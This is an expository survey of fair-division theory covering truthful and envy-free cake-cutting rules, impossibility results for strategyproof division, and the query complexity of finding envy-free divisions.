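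The difficulty comes from the cake that nobody asks for. If the rule has to give it to someone, that person can report wanting cake only up to an earlier point, receive the part they left out anyway, and claim a larger share of the rest.

### Eating from opposite ends

Bei and colleagues give a rule that avoids this problem by allowing scattered pieces. It works for any two people with piecewise-uniform values, including people who want several separate intervals.

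Ann starts at the left end of the cake and Ben at the right. They eat towards each other at the same speed, each skipping the parts they reported not wanting. More precisely, the referee finds the first point t at which the parts left of t that Ann wants have the same total length as the parts right of t that Ben wants. Ann gets the parts she wants left of t and the parts Ben doesn't want right of t. Ben gets the rest.

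Suppose Ann's deadline is 1 and Ben's is 0.5. Ben jumps to 0.5, and they meet at 0.25. Ben gets [0.25, 0.5], and Ann gets the intervals on either side of it, [0, 0.25] and [0.5, 1]. Ben doesn't want the second of these. Ann's share is worth 0.75 to her, and Ben's is worth 0.25 to him, or half of what he wants.

The rule is envy-free. Any cake that Ben gets and Ann wants lies to the right of t, and Ben wants it too, so its length is at most that of the cake he wants there. That equals the length of the cake Ann wants and gets on the left, so Ann doesn't envy Ben. The same argument shows that Ben doesn't envy Ann.

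It is also efficient. Every stretch that somebody wants goes to a person who wants it, so the two values add up to the total length of wanted cake, which is the largest sum any division can give.

To see that the rule is truthful, suppose Ann lies. If t moves left or stays where it is, she gains nothing. She already got everything she wanted to the left of the new t. She now gets only what Ben doesn't want between the new and old positions, where honesty would have given her everything she wanted.

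If t moves right, the cake Ben wants to the right of t shrinks or stays the same length. The cake Ann claims on the left has that same length, so it can't grow either. She also can't gain from the cake on the right that Ben doesn't want, because that region has shrunk. The same reasoning applies to Ben.

Hiding part of what you want, which defeated the connected rule, now leaves you worse off. Suppose Ann's deadline is 0.5 and Ben's is 1. If both are honest, they meet at 0.5 and each gets 0.5. If Ben reports 0.5 to hide the second half of what he wants, they meet at 0.25. Ben then gets only [0.25, 0.5], and the half he hid goes to Ann.

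The rule treats people differently depending on which end of the cake they eat from. A person with a deadline of 0.5, facing someone who wants the whole cake, gets 0.5 if they eat from the left but only 0.25 if they eat from the right. Some unequal treatment of this kind is unavoidable. Bei and colleagues call a rule anonymous if swapping two people's reports swaps the values they receive, and they prove that no anonymous rule that gives out the whole cake is both truthful and envy-free, even for two people with deadlines.

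In outline, when both people report x, somebody gets the cake just after x. Truthfulness and anonymity then imply that if both report a slightly later deadline y, each gets exactly half of the cake between x and y. There are uncountably many values of x but only countably many rational values of y, so some y satisfies this condition for infinitely many values of x. But the rule cuts the cake into finitely many intervals, and the condition can hold for at most one x in each interval.

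### Letting the referee discard cake

Free disposal makes a connected rule possible. In a rule from Bei and colleagues, the referee discards everything after the later deadline and cuts the rest in half. The person with the earlier deadline gets the left half, and the other person gets the right half.

This rule is connected, truthful and envy-free, but it can waste cake. If Ann's deadline is 1 and Ben's is 0.2, Ben gets [0, 0.5] but has no use for the last 0.3, which Ann wants. Moving the cut to 0.2 would help Ann without hurting Ben, so the division isn't efficient even among connected divisions.

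The waste disappears if the person with the earlier deadline never gets cake beyond it. Let x be the earlier deadline and y the later one. The referee cuts at c, the smaller of x and y/2, gives [0, c] to the person with the earlier deadline and [c, y] to the other, and discards the rest. If the deadlines are equal, a fixed order decides who gets the left piece.

This variant is connected, envy-free, fully efficient and truthful for two people with deadlines. The first three properties are easy to check:

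- Each person gets a single interval.
- The person with the later deadline gets y − c, which is at least y/2, while the other piece has length c, which is at most y/2. If c = x, the person with the earlier deadline has everything they want. If c = y/2, the two pieces have equal length, and all of the left piece is useful to that person. So nobody envies anyone.
- All the cake up to y goes to someone who wants it, so the sum of the values is as large as possible.

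To check truthfulness, suppose Ann's true deadline is a, Ben reports b, and Ann reports r. If r is below b, she gets [0, min(r, b/2)]. If r is above b, she gets [min(b, r/2), r]. If r equals b, she gets one half of [0, b].

**Ann's deadline is earlier than b.** If she is honest, she gets a piece worth min(a, b/2) to her. No other report below b gives her more. If she reports more than b, her piece starts at b/2 or later, so it is worth at most a − b/2 to her, or nothing if a is below b/2. Either way she gets less than she would by being honest, because a is less than b. If she reports exactly b, the left half is worth min(a, b/2) to her and the right half is worth no more.

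**Ann's deadline, a, is later than b.** If she reports it honestly, she gets the larger of a − b and a/2. If she reports b or less, she gets at most b/2, which is less than a/2. If she reports some r between b and a, she gets the larger of r − b and r/2, which is less than she gets by being honest. If she reports more than a, her piece starts at the same point or later, and any extra cake at its end comes after her deadline, so she gains nothing.

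**Ann's deadline equals b.** If she is honest, she gets b/2. Reporting an earlier deadline gives her at most b/2, and reporting a later one gives her a piece that starts at b/2 or later, so she can't gain by lying.

The table compares the three rules when Ann's deadline is 1 and Ben's is 0.2, with Ann eating from the left in the first rule.

| Rule | Ann's share | Ben's share | Value to Ann | Value to Ben |
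|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating from opposite ends | [0, 0.1] and [0.2, 1] | [0.1, 0.2] | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Cut at half the later deadline | [0.5, 1] | [0, 0.5] | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Cut at min(x, y/2) | [0.2, 1] | [0, 0.2] | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The variant also follows from an earlier procedure, the "expansion process" in *Envy-free Mechanisms with Minimum Number of Cuts* (Alijani, Farhadi and colleagues, 2017), which is for people who each want one interval. Each person's share starts with zero length at the left end of their interval, and all the shares grow to the right at the same speed. A share that runs into the next one pushes it to the right.

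With two deadlines, both shares start at 0, with the earlier deadline on the left. They grow until the left share reaches x or the right one reaches y, so the left share has length min(x, y/2). If the left share reaches x first, the other person gets the rest of the cake up to y. This gives the same pieces as the variant. The main version of the procedure assumes that every part of the cake is wanted by at least one person, so here the cake has to end at y.

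### What discarding achieves

When everyone is honest, the variant discards only cake that nobody wants, so free disposal does not reduce efficiency. It serves only to deter lies, because anyone who hides part of what they want may lose it.

Suppose the referee used the same rule but gave Ann the cake after the later reported deadline. If Ann's deadline is 0.6 and Ben's is 0.5, an honest report gives Ann 0.3. If she reported 0.5, she would get only 0.25 of the cake up to that point, but she would also get everything after it, including another 0.1 that she wants, for a total of 0.35. If the leftover cake went to Ben instead, he could do the same when his deadline was later. So the deterrent works only if the referee can keep the leftover cake from everyone, which is harder with land than with machine time.

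Bei and colleagues also consider position-oblivious rules, under which the value each person gets depends only on how much cake each group of people wants, not on where it lies. For example, such a rule can't favour someone for wanting the left half instead of the right. The table shows which extra properties a truthful, envy-free rule for two people can have.

| Extra property | Values allowed | All cake given out | Free disposal |
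|---|---|---|---|
| None | Piecewise-uniform | Possible | Possible |
| Connected | Deadlines | Impossible | Possible |
| Anonymous | Deadlines | Impossible | Possible |
| Position-oblivious | Piecewise-uniform | Impossible | Possible |

Free disposal makes a connected rule possible here only because the values are so simple. Menon and Larson (2017) show in *Deterministic, Strategyproof, and Fair Cake Cutting* that when values are piecewise constant, no truthful connected rule can be even approximately proportional.

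### More than two deadlines

With free disposal, the variant extends to any number of people with deadlines. The referee lists the deadlines from earliest to latest and divides the first by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3, and so on. If the smallest result is s and comes from the kth deadline, the first k people get consecutive intervals of length s. The referee then repeats the procedure with the remaining people and cake.

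Everyone's interval ends at or before their deadline, because the ith interval ends at i × s, and s is at most the ith deadline divided by i.

Suppose Ann's deadline is 0.3, Ben's is 0.4 and Cara's is 0.9. The three results are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, so Ann gets [0, 0.2] and Ben gets [0.2, 0.4]. Cara then gets [0.4, 0.9], and the referee discards the last tenth. The expansion process gives the same intervals.

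Bei and colleagues have a different rule for deadlines that gives out all the cake. The referee puts the people in a fixed order and gives them consecutive intervals of equal length. The intervals are as long as they can be without any person's interval going past that person's deadline. Someone whose interval ends at their deadline then drops out. The others keep what they have and repeat the procedure with the rest of the cake, in the same order. The last person left gets everything that remains.

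This rule is envy-free because everyone gets the same length of wanted cake in each round they take part in, and people who drop out want nothing that comes later. Ann can't gain by reporting an earlier deadline, because she might drop out too soon. A later one could only give her cake after her true deadline. But the result depends on the order:

| | Connected rule with disposal | Order Ann, Ben, Cara | Order Cara, Ben, Ann |
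|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (deadline 0.3) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Ben (deadline 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Cara (deadline 0.9) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Intervals given out | 3 | 3 | 6 |

In the last column, the first round gives each person an interval of length 0.1, and Ann drops out. Cara and Ben then get 0.05 each, and Ben drops out. Cara takes everything from 0.4 onwards and ends up with three separate intervals, while Ben has two. Since exactly one person drops out each round, n people need at most n(n + 1)/2 − 1 cuts.

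### Wanting any set of intervals

Chen and colleagues gave a truthful, envy-free and fully efficient rule for any number of people with piecewise-uniform values. The rule uses free disposal and is based on an average that *Fair Division with Bounded Sharing* (2019) describes. To calculate this average for each group of people, the referee divides the total length of cake that at least one member wants by the number of members.

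The referee chooses a group with the smallest average and gives each member exactly that length of cake, all from parts the member wants. This uses up all the cake that anyone in the group wants. The referee repeats the procedure with the remaining people and cake, and finally discards any cake that nobody wants.

The chosen group's members can always be given their full shares, because every smaller group within it has an average at least as large and so wants enough cake to fill its own members' shares. With deadlines, each person gets the same value as under the connected rule, because the first k people together want only the cake up to the kth deadline.

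The averages never fall from one round to the next, so someone who gets their share later has at least as much wanted cake as anyone who got theirs earlier, and doesn't envy them. People in earlier groups don't envy later ones because nothing they want is left for the later groups.

*Simple Envy-Free and Truthful Mechanisms for Cake Cutting* (Asano, 2021) gives a proof of truthfulness, originally from Chen and colleagues, that can be explained using these averages. If Ann's lie puts her in a group with a smaller or equal average, her share is at most as long as her honest share. If the average is larger, the groups before her true one are unaffected. The other members of her true group still get at least as much as before, all of it from cake that the group wants. The rest of that cake includes everything Ann wants that is still available, and it is at most as long as her honest share.

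The proof depends on the length of wanted cake each person gets, not on where it lies. The referee can therefore rearrange the shares to reduce the number of cuts without giving anyone a new reason to lie.

According to Alijani and colleagues, the number of cuts the original rule makes can grow in proportion to n²m, where m is the number of intervals each person wants. Asano shows how to keep each person's value the same with at most 2K − 2 cuts, where K is the total number of intervals people want, counted separately for each person.

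### When everyone wants one interval

If each person wants a single interval, K is n, so Asano's limit is 2n − 2 cuts. Alijani and colleagues show that their expansion process gives a truthful, envy-free rule with n − 1 cuts, the number a connected division takes, if no wanted interval lies inside another, except where the two share an endpoint. Deadlines meet this condition because all the intervals start at 0.

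The process can fail when one interval lies strictly inside another. Suppose Ann wants the whole cake and Ben wants only [0.4, 0.6]. Ben's share grows until it fills his interval, which splits the remaining cake in two. Ann's share then grows to fill [0, 0.4] but can't extend past Ben's, so nobody gets [0.6, 1], although Ann wants it.

No connected division of this cake is both envy-free and fully efficient. Ben needs at least half of his interval to avoid envy, and Ann must get everything outside it, so her share lies on both sides of his, which takes two cuts.

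The same holds for larger groups. Suppose Ann wants the whole cake, and each of the other n − 1 people wants only a short stretch, with gaps between the stretches and at both ends of the cake. An envy-free, fully efficient division must give each of these people part of their own stretch and give Ann all the gaps. This takes at least two cuts per stretch, or 2n − 2 in total, so the limit of 2n − 2 cuts cannot be lowered for this kind of value.

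Alijani and colleagues claimed to reach this number with a more complicated mechanism that rearranges shares when one can't grow any further. The journal version, *Expand the shares together* (Seddighin and colleagues, 2018), includes the same mechanism. But Asano and Umeda, in *An Envy-free and Truthful Mechanism for the Cake-cutting Problem* (2020), showed that it was neither envy-free nor truthful. Asano reports that Alijani and colleagues later corrected it. Asano and Umeda also gave a replacement with at most 2n − 2 cuts, described in *Cake Cutting* (2020).

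Asano's later rule is simpler. The referee still chooses groups with the smallest average, but the people in each group take their shares in the order their wanted intervals end, earliest first. Each person takes the leftmost remaining cake they want until they have the required length. The referee then removes the group's cake, joins the remaining parts and continues. Putting the removed cake back can split someone's share.

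This method doesn't always find the fewest cuts. In an example from Asano, five people each get 0.2 of the cake, but the last column of the table shows that each person could have received that amount in a single piece.

| | Wants | Share under Asano's rule | A connected share of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | [0.1, 0.6] | [0.1, 0.3] | [0.2, 0.4] |
| Ben | [0.3, 0.7] | [0.3, 0.5] | [0.4, 0.6] |
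| Cara | [0, 0.8] | [0, 0.1] and [0.5, 0.6] | [0, 0.2] |
| Dan | [0.5, 0.8] | [0.6, 0.8] | [0.6, 0.8] |
| Eve | [0.3, 1] | [0.8, 1] | [0.8, 1] |

The rule splits Cara's share because Ann and Ben choose before her. Asano and Umeda suggest a check that would avoid this. Before using their more complicated procedure, the referee can cut the group's cake into equal intervals and see whether each person can have one that lies within the part they want. In a ten-person example of theirs, using this check wherever possible reduces the cuts from 14 to 11.

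## Truthful rules when any values may be reported

With deadlines, people could lie only about where their interest in the cake ends. Piecewise-constant densities also describe how much someone wants each part, so people can lie in many more ways. Even for two people, a rule that guarantees fair shares must use randomness to ensure that nobody gains by lying.

### Two people and one cut

The proof for connected pieces takes a few lines. On the cake that is vanilla on the left and chocolate on the right, Ann's halving point is 3/8 and Ben's is 1/2. If the referee gives out the whole cake, an envy-free cut must lie between the two reported halving points, and Ann must get the left piece.

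Ann can again get as close to all the vanilla as she likes by reporting a halving point just below 1/2. A truthful rule has to give her at least as much when she is honest, so it must cut at 1/2. But Ben could get almost everything to the right of 3/8 by reporting a halving point just above 3/8, so a truthful rule must also cut at 3/8, which is impossible with a single cut.

In *Deterministic, Strategyproof, and Fair Cake Cutting*, Menon and Larson measure how much people can gain from such lies. Under any connected, proportional rule for two people, someone can sometimes gain almost half the cake by lying, but never more than half, because an honest person already gets half. They also present a proportional rule that limits the gain to a quarter of the cake, but it may give a person two separate intervals. Bu and colleagues are sceptical of limits like this, because people would still have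 a reason to lie.

### Why scattered pieces do not help

Scattered pieces give the referee much more freedom, but still not enough. Bu and colleagues proved that no deterministic rule, meaning one that uses no chance, is both truthful and proportional. This settled the question that Chen and colleagues had asked about truthful and fair procedures. The theorem holds even when:

- there are only two people;
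- their densities are piecewise-constant;
- they both value every part of the cake;
- the referee may discard any of it.

The theorem also excludes every truthful, envy-free rule that gives out the whole cake, since such a rule would be proportional. It doesn't exclude the rule that discards the whole cake, which is truthful and envy-free but not proportional.

The proof assumes that a truthful, proportional rule exists and applies it to six cases. The table divides the cake into four parts of equal length, each of which may consist of separate pieces. Parts 1 and 2 are what the rule gives Ann in case 1, and parts 1 and 3 are what it gives her in case 3. A proportional share is half of a person's own total, which need not be 1 because the densities aren't scaled.

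| Case | Ann's density on parts 1, 2, 3, 4 | Ben's density on parts 1, 2, 3, 4 | Ann gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.01, 0.01, 1, 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.01, 0.01, 1, 1 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 4 |
| 4 | 1, 0.01, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.01, 1, 1 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 4 |
| 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.99, 0.01, 1, 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 |
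| 6 | 1, 0.01, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.99, 0.01, 1, 1 | ? | ? |

**Case 1.** Both people value the cake evenly, so each needs half its length.

**Case 2.** Ann needs half the length, so Ben gets at most half. If he reported an even density, as in case 1, he would get parts 3 and 4. These are the best half of the cake for him, so a truthful rule must give him exactly those parts.

**Case 3.** Ann gets at most half the length, or she would have reported this density in case 2. If she had less than half of parts 3 and 4, she would need to make up the shortfall with twice as much cake from parts 1 and 2, which would take her over half the length. If Ben had less than half of parts 3 and 4, he would need 100 times as much cake from parts 1 and 2 to make up his shortfall, leaving Ann too little. So each gets exactly half of parts 3 and 4, and therefore needs half of parts 1 and 2.

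**Case 4.** Ann again gets at most half the length, for the same reason. If she reported her density from case 3, she would get parts 1 and 3, which are the best half for her. She must therefore get those parts in this case too, and Ben needs everything else.

**Case 5.** Ann needs half the length. Ben could get parts 3 and 4, his best half, by reporting his density from case 2, so the division is the same as in that case.

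**Case 6.** Ben needs a value of 0.375. He can't get more than 0.2525 from parts 3 and 4, or he would have reported this density in case 4. Part 2 is worth only 0.0025 to him, so he needs at least 0.12 from part 1, which is almost half of it. But Ann could get parts 1 and 2, worth 0.2525 to her, by reporting an even density, as in case 5. Parts 2, 3 and 4 together are worth only 0.01 to her, so she needs almost all of part 1, which leaves too little for Ben.

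If the pieces must be connected, the contradiction already appears in case 3. Parts 1 and 2 then make up one half of the interval and parts 3 and 4 the other. Each person needs a piece that extends a quarter of the cake's length on both sides of the midpoint, and only one can have it. In *Chore Cutting*, Sanpui (2023) uses three similar cases to prove the same impossibility for unpleasant work.

### What the theorem rules out

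If two people value every part of the cake, an efficient rule gives out all of it, so the theorem applies. Therefore, no deterministic rule can be envy-free, efficient and truthful for every list of piecewise-constant densities, whether or not the pieces must be connected.

Bu and colleagues show that no truthful rule can guarantee each of two people even 97.5% of their proportional share. They leave open whether one could guarantee some lower percentage. If people may find parts of the cake worthless, it isn't even known whether a truthful rule can always give everyone something they value.

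The case of three or more people is also partly open. The usual way to extend a two-person result is to add people who want only their own separate segments, but that fails here because it lowers the fair share of the original two from 1/2 to 1/n. For connected pieces, the earlier theorem of Menon and Larson covers any number of people and any guaranteed minimum share, as long as the referee gives out every part that somebody wants.

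Other researchers had also proved special cases before the general theorem. Sanpui credits a 2017 paper by Xiaohui Bei and others with showing that a truthful rule can't be envy-free if the pieces must be connected. The paper showed the same for rules that never give people cake they don't want, position-oblivious rules, and rules under which people report one after another. Aziz and Ye had shown that a truthful rule can't be both proportional and fully efficient.

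### Efficiency and dictators

A truthful rule cannot be fully efficient if it guarantees each person even a tiny fraction of a fair share. Bu and colleagues prove this for two people whose densities never fall from left to right and change at most once.

Suppose Ann and Ben both value the cake evenly, and Ben's share includes the right-hand end, from some point s to 1. If Ben instead values only that end, a truthful rule must still give him all of it, because otherwise he could get it by reporting an even density. Full efficiency then gives Ann everything to the left of s.

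Suppose that Ben's density stays the same, but Ann values the right-hand end highly and the rest very little. She still gets everything left of s, because Ben doesn't want it, but this is worth so little to her that she must also get some of the right-hand end. If Ann actually valued the cake evenly, she could therefore get this extra cake by reporting these values instead.

If efficiency is not required, a truthful, envy-free rule exists for densities that never fall from left to right. With two people, the referee cuts the cake wherever Ann reports a change in her density, then gives her the left half of each segment and Ben the right half. Ann values the two shares equally, and Ben likes his at least as much as hers. If Ann hides a change, the referee merges two segments and gives her more of the part she likes less. Ben's report has no effect. The rule relies on scattered pieces, since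 each person gets one interval from every segment.

Some theorems reach a more restrictive conclusion without assuming fairness. According to Menon and Larson, James Schummer showed in 1996 that when people divide separate goods that can each be split, the only truthful and fully efficient rules are dictatorships, in which the same person always gets everything. This result carries over to piecewise-constant densities because uniform segments with fixed boundaries behave like such goods. Thomson's theorem for two people sharing a pie is similar but compares only divisions into arcs.

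Simina Brânzei and Peter Bro Miltersen proved a dictatorship theorem in 2015 that doesn't assume efficiency either. In the protocols it covers, the referee asks people how much an interval is worth to them, or where to cut so that a piece has a given value, but never sees anyone's full density. People can adapt their lies to the answers they have already heard. For two people who both value every part of the cake, every truthful deterministic protocol of this kind is a dictatorship, and for three or more such people, at least one gets nothing.

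In Brânzei and Miltersen's model, the referee can cut only at points that people have named in their answers. This rules out cutting the cake into equal lengths, which would otherwise be a counterexample because it is truthful and gives everyone something.

### Drawing lots

A rule that uses randomness can still be truthful if people care only about their average result. In a rule by Elchanan Mossel and Omer Tamuz, the referee cuts the cake at every point where anybody's reported density changes. The referee then cuts each segment into n equal lengths and gives one to each person at random.

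Each person's reported density is constant on each segment, so they value its n parts equally. Everyone therefore values every share at exactly 1/n, and nobody envies anyone, whatever the draw.

Ann can't raise the average value of her share by lying, because every bit of cake goes to her with probability 1/n, whatever she reports. If she is honest, she also takes no risk, since her share is always worth exactly 1/n to her. Ma, Tao and Wang (2026), in *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee*, call a rule "truthful-in-expectation" if a lie may help in a particular draw but never on average.

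But the rule cuts the cake into many small parts. If ten people each report nine changes in density, all at different points, there are 91 segments and 910 parts. This can take 909 cuts, while a connected division takes nine. Nobody gains from differences in taste, either. On the cake with chocolate at both ends, Ann and Ben get 1/2 each, although separating the flavours would give each of them 2/3.

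With connected pieces, a lottery doesn't help if every possible outcome has to be envy-free. On the cake with vanilla on the left and chocolate on the right, Ann can still lie and be sure of getting almost everything up to 1/2. A truthful rule must give her at least as much on average when she is honest, and since the cut can never be to the right of 1/2, it must always be at 1/2. But by the same reasoning about Ben, the cut must always be at 3/8, which is a contradiction.

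If only the chances have to be fair, the referee can draw lots for the whole cake. This rule is truthful and keeps the cake in one piece, and it is fully efficient if everyone values every part, but all the losers envy the winner.

### Lies that are not obvious

Another option is to keep the rule deterministic and weaken truthfulness. Requiring only that honesty be best when everyone else is honest is no weaker than the original requirement because, as Bu and colleagues point out, whatever the others report could be their true values.

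*Obvious Manipulations in Cake-Cutting* (Ortega and Segal-Halevi, 2019) adapts a weaker test, which Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill proposed for other kinds of rule and which compares only best and worst cases. A profitable lie is obvious if its best possible result is better than the best from honesty, or if its worst possible result is better than the worst from honesty. A rule is not obviously manipulable if no profitable lie is obvious.

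Cut-and-choose is not truthful, because a cutter who lies may get more than half the cake by their own measure, while an honest one never does.

A rule called "leftmost leaves" passes. Each of the n people marks the point where the cake to the left is worth 1/n to them. The person with the leftmost mark takes everything up to it and leaves. Each remaining person then marks off a piece worth 1/k of their value for the remaining cake, where k is the number of people left, and the process repeats. The resulting division is connected and proportional, but with three or more people, someone who leaves early may envy someone who stays.

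In Ann's best case, everyone else gets a sliver and she gets nearly the whole cake, so no lie can improve her best case. If she is honest, her worst case is a piece worth 1/n of the cake to her. If she lies and the others' values are almost the same as those she reports, tiny differences decide which of n pieces she gets. These pieces make up the whole cake, so at least one is worth 1/n or less to her by her true values.

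How the referee asks for people's values also affects whether they can gain by lying. In the older moving-knife procedure, a knife slides from left to right until someone claims the piece behind it. Once the knife reaches Ann's honest stopping point, stopping gives her exactly her fair share, while waiting might give her more. Ortega and Segal-Halevi therefore classify this procedure as obviously manipulable. But Bu and colleagues show that it passes the test if everyone reports their whole density at the start and the referee simulates the knife.

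The distinction may matter in practice. Ortega and Segal-Halevi cite a 2019 study by Maria Kyropoulou and others in which people manipulated leftmost leaves less often than other procedures, and suggest their theory partly explains why.

### Lies that cannot backfire

People who know nothing about the others may care less about how much they could gain by lying than about whether lying could leave them worse off. Bu and colleagues therefore consider safe lies, which never leave the liar worse off than honesty would, whatever the others report. They call a rule risk-averse truthful if no safe lie ever leaves the liar better off.

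The simulated moving knife fails this test with three or more people. Suppose there are three, and each always marks off a third of the whole cake's value, even after someone has left. Ann values the cake evenly but reports a density of 3/2 on the first sixth, 1/2 on the second sixth and 1 on the rest. Any interval worth a third under her report is at least a third of the cake long, so she still gets a fair share. If she would have left last after reporting honestly, she still leaves last and gets the same piece.

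The lie therefore cannot hurt Ann, and it sometimes helps her. If Ben leaves first with the interval from 0 to 1/9, Ann's next mark is at 1/2 instead of 4/9, so she can leave with a longer piece.

The same lie can backfire under leftmost leaves, where Ann and Cara each mark off half of what remains after Ben leaves. The lie moves Ann's mark from 5/9 to 7/12. If Cara's mark is at 0.57, Ann would get about 0.444 of the cake by being honest, but only 0.43 by lying, because Cara then leaves before her.

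The table shows how four connected, proportional rules perform when everyone values every part of the cake and reports their whole density at the start. Under the Even–Paz rule, the referee uses people's marks to divide them and the cake into two groups, then repeats this within each group. In the last rule, by Bu and colleagues, each person marks n − 1 points that divide the cake into n parts they value equally. The first piece ends at the leftmost first mark and goes to the person who made it. The second ends at the leftmost second mark among the remaining people, and so on.

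| Rule | No obvious lies | No safe, profitable lies | Every profitable lie risks less than 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated moving knife | Yes | No | No |
| Even–Paz | Yes | Yes | No |
| Leftmost leaves | Yes | Yes | No |
| Equal-value marks | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### How much a liar has to know

People often know something about their neighbours' tastes, which can help them lie safely. *It's Not All Black and White* (Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao, 2025) defines a rule's RAT-degree (short for "risk-avoiding truthfulness") as the smallest number of other people whose reports someone would have to know to find a lie that never leaves them worse off and sometimes leaves them better off. A degree of 0 means that such a lie exists even for someone who knows nothing about the others. If no such lie exists even for someone who knows all the other reports, the rule is truthful and its degree is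 n.

Leftmost leaves and the rule with equal-value marks both have a RAT-degree of 1, so knowing one other person's report can be enough to misreport safely. Suppose three people use leftmost leaves. Ann values the cake evenly and knows that almost all of Ben's value lies between 0.34 and 0.40, but she knows nothing about Cara. Ann moves her first mark from 1/3 to 0.35, still to the left of Ben's at about 0.36.

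| Cara's first mark | Ann's share if she is honest | Ann's share if she lies |
|---|---|---|
| Left of 1/3 | Everything after Cara and Ben leave | The same |
| Between 1/3 and 0.35 | 1/3 | More than 0.6 |
| Right of 0.35 | 1/3 | 0.35 |

In the middle row, the lie lets Cara leave first. Ben then leaves with a piece that ends before 0.38, and Ann gets the rest. The lie never hurts Ann, and it usually helps her unless Cara's mark is to the left of 1/3.

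If pieces may be scattered, a rule can have a RAT-degree of n − 1, which means a liar needs to know everyone else's report. One such rule is a deterministic version of the lottery. The referee still cuts every segment into n equal parts, but changes the order of the people from one segment to the next in a fixed rotation. If Ann is missing even one report, she can't tell her place in the order on any segment. This rule is envy-free, but it makes as many cuts as the lottery and gives nobody more than 1/n.

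Hartman and colleagues also give a proportional and fully efficient rule with a RAT-degree of n − 1. The referee uses the reports to put people in order, then chooses the proportional division that is best for the first person, breaking ties in favour of the second, and so on. The order is so sensitive to the reports that, whatever lie Ann tells, if she doesn't know one other person's report, it could be one for which honesty would put her first and the lie would put her last.

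Hartman and colleagues leave open whether any proportional, connected rule has a RAT-degree of at least 2. For two people, the theorem of Bu and colleagues rules this out, because a degree of 2 would make the rule truthful. For three or more people, the question appears to be open. The RAT-degree of the Nash rule with scattered pieces also appears to be open, though Hartman and colleagues conjecture that it is n − 1.

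## Finding a connected envy-free division

A connected envy-free division always exists, but a referee still has to find one. This can be hard even if everyone answers honestly, which we assume from now on.

### Asking about values

A value density can have any shape, so people may be unable to write theirs down. In the standard model, named after Jack Robertson and William Webb, the referee instead asks them two kinds of question, the same two that Brânzei and Miltersen's theorem allows. In an evaluation query, the referee asks someone how much an interval is worth to them, and in a cut query, where a piece that starts at a given point must end to be worth a given amount.

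Cut-and-choose takes two queries. Ann marks the end of a piece that starts at 0 and is worth 1/2 to her, and Ben says what that piece is worth to him. The total includes only queries, so the referee can do any amount of calculation between them. A protocol is finite if it always stops, and bounded if the number of queries has a limit that doesn't depend on people's values.

*Envy-free cake divisions cannot be found by finite protocols* (Stromquist, 2008) describes a loophole that arises because answers are exact real numbers. Each person but one could encode their whole density in the digits of a single number and mark the cake at that point. The last person could then read the marks and work out an envy-free division. People who answer honestly can't use this trick, because each mark has to be at the point the query specifies.

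### One right pair of cuts

Stromquist proved that no finite protocol always finds an exact connected envy-free division for three or more people. The proof uses cakes on which only one pair of cuts works, such as this one, where each person's density is constant on each third.

| | First third | Second third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Ben | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
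| Cara | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

With cuts at 1/3 and 2/3, Ann, Ben and Cara can take the pieces in that order without envy. No other cuts work:

- If the middle piece only grows, Ann and Ben both insist on it.
- If it only shrinks, nobody accepts it.
- If both cuts move right, Ann and Cara prefer the left piece to the right one, so Ben must take the right piece. He accepts it only if the first cut has passed over at least twice as much value, by his measure, as the second. All the densities lie between 0.84 and 1.08, so Ann and Cara also think that the first cut has passed over more value. Both of them then want the left piece, and nobody takes the middle one. If both cuts move left, the argument is the mirror image.

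A protocol must therefore mark exactly the right two points, but the answers it receives can't determine where they are. Suppose Ann is about to mark one of them. We can adjust Ben's and Cara's densities near the two points so that all earlier answers stay the same but the right cuts move, and Ann's mark misses. If we do this whenever the protocol is about to succeed, with smaller and smaller adjustments, the densities converge to those of a cake for which it never finds the cuts. Stromquist compares the task to guessing an arbitrary real number when told only whether each guess is too high or too low.

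The theorem assumes that the referee gives out the whole cake. If the referee may leave some of it unallocated (free disposal), *Waste Makes Haste* (2015) gives bounded protocols for connected, envy-free pieces. With three people, each can still get at least a third of the cake by their own measure.

### What scattered pieces allow

Scattered pieces also remove the obstacle. John Selfridge and John Conway independently found a protocol for three people that uses at most five cuts:

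1. Ann cuts the cake into three pieces she values equally.
2. Ben trims his favourite piece until it ties with his second favourite, and sets the trimmings aside.
3. Cara takes a piece, then Ben, then Ann. Ben must take the trimmed piece if Cara didn't.
4. Suppose Cara has the trimmed piece. Ben divides the trimmings into three parts he values equally. Cara chooses a part first, then Ann, then Ben. (If Ben has the trimmed piece, he and Cara swap roles in this step.)

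The last step works because Ann can't envy Cara, however the trimmings are divided. Even with all of them added back, Cara's piece would be worth only 1/3 to Ann, and Ann already has that much.

One person dominates another if they value their own share at least as much as the other's share plus all the cake that is still unassigned. Protocols for larger numbers of people add to people's shares until everyone outside some group dominates everyone inside it. The group's members can then divide the remaining cake among themselves. This method requires scattered pieces, because each round adds separate bits to people's shares.

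In *A Discrete and Bounded Envy-Free Cake Cutting Protocol* (2016), Haris Aziz and Simon Mackenzie gave the first bounded protocol for any number of people. The protocol's limit on the number of queries for n people was a tower of six n's, or n^n^n^n^n^n. For three people, a tower of only four 3s has more than three trillion digits.

The limit on the number of queries fell quickly in 2026. *Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Polynomial Expected Queries* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) gave a randomized protocol that needs about n³⁰ queries on average. *A Deterministic Polynomial-Query Protocol for Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Aziz, 2026) then gave a deterministic one that needs at most about n⁶ log n. Lean, a program that checks proofs, has verified a version with a limit of n⁷ log n. *The Query Complexity of Envy-Free Division* (Farhadi and Hajiaghayi, 2026) shows that even randomized protocols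 need about n² queries on average.

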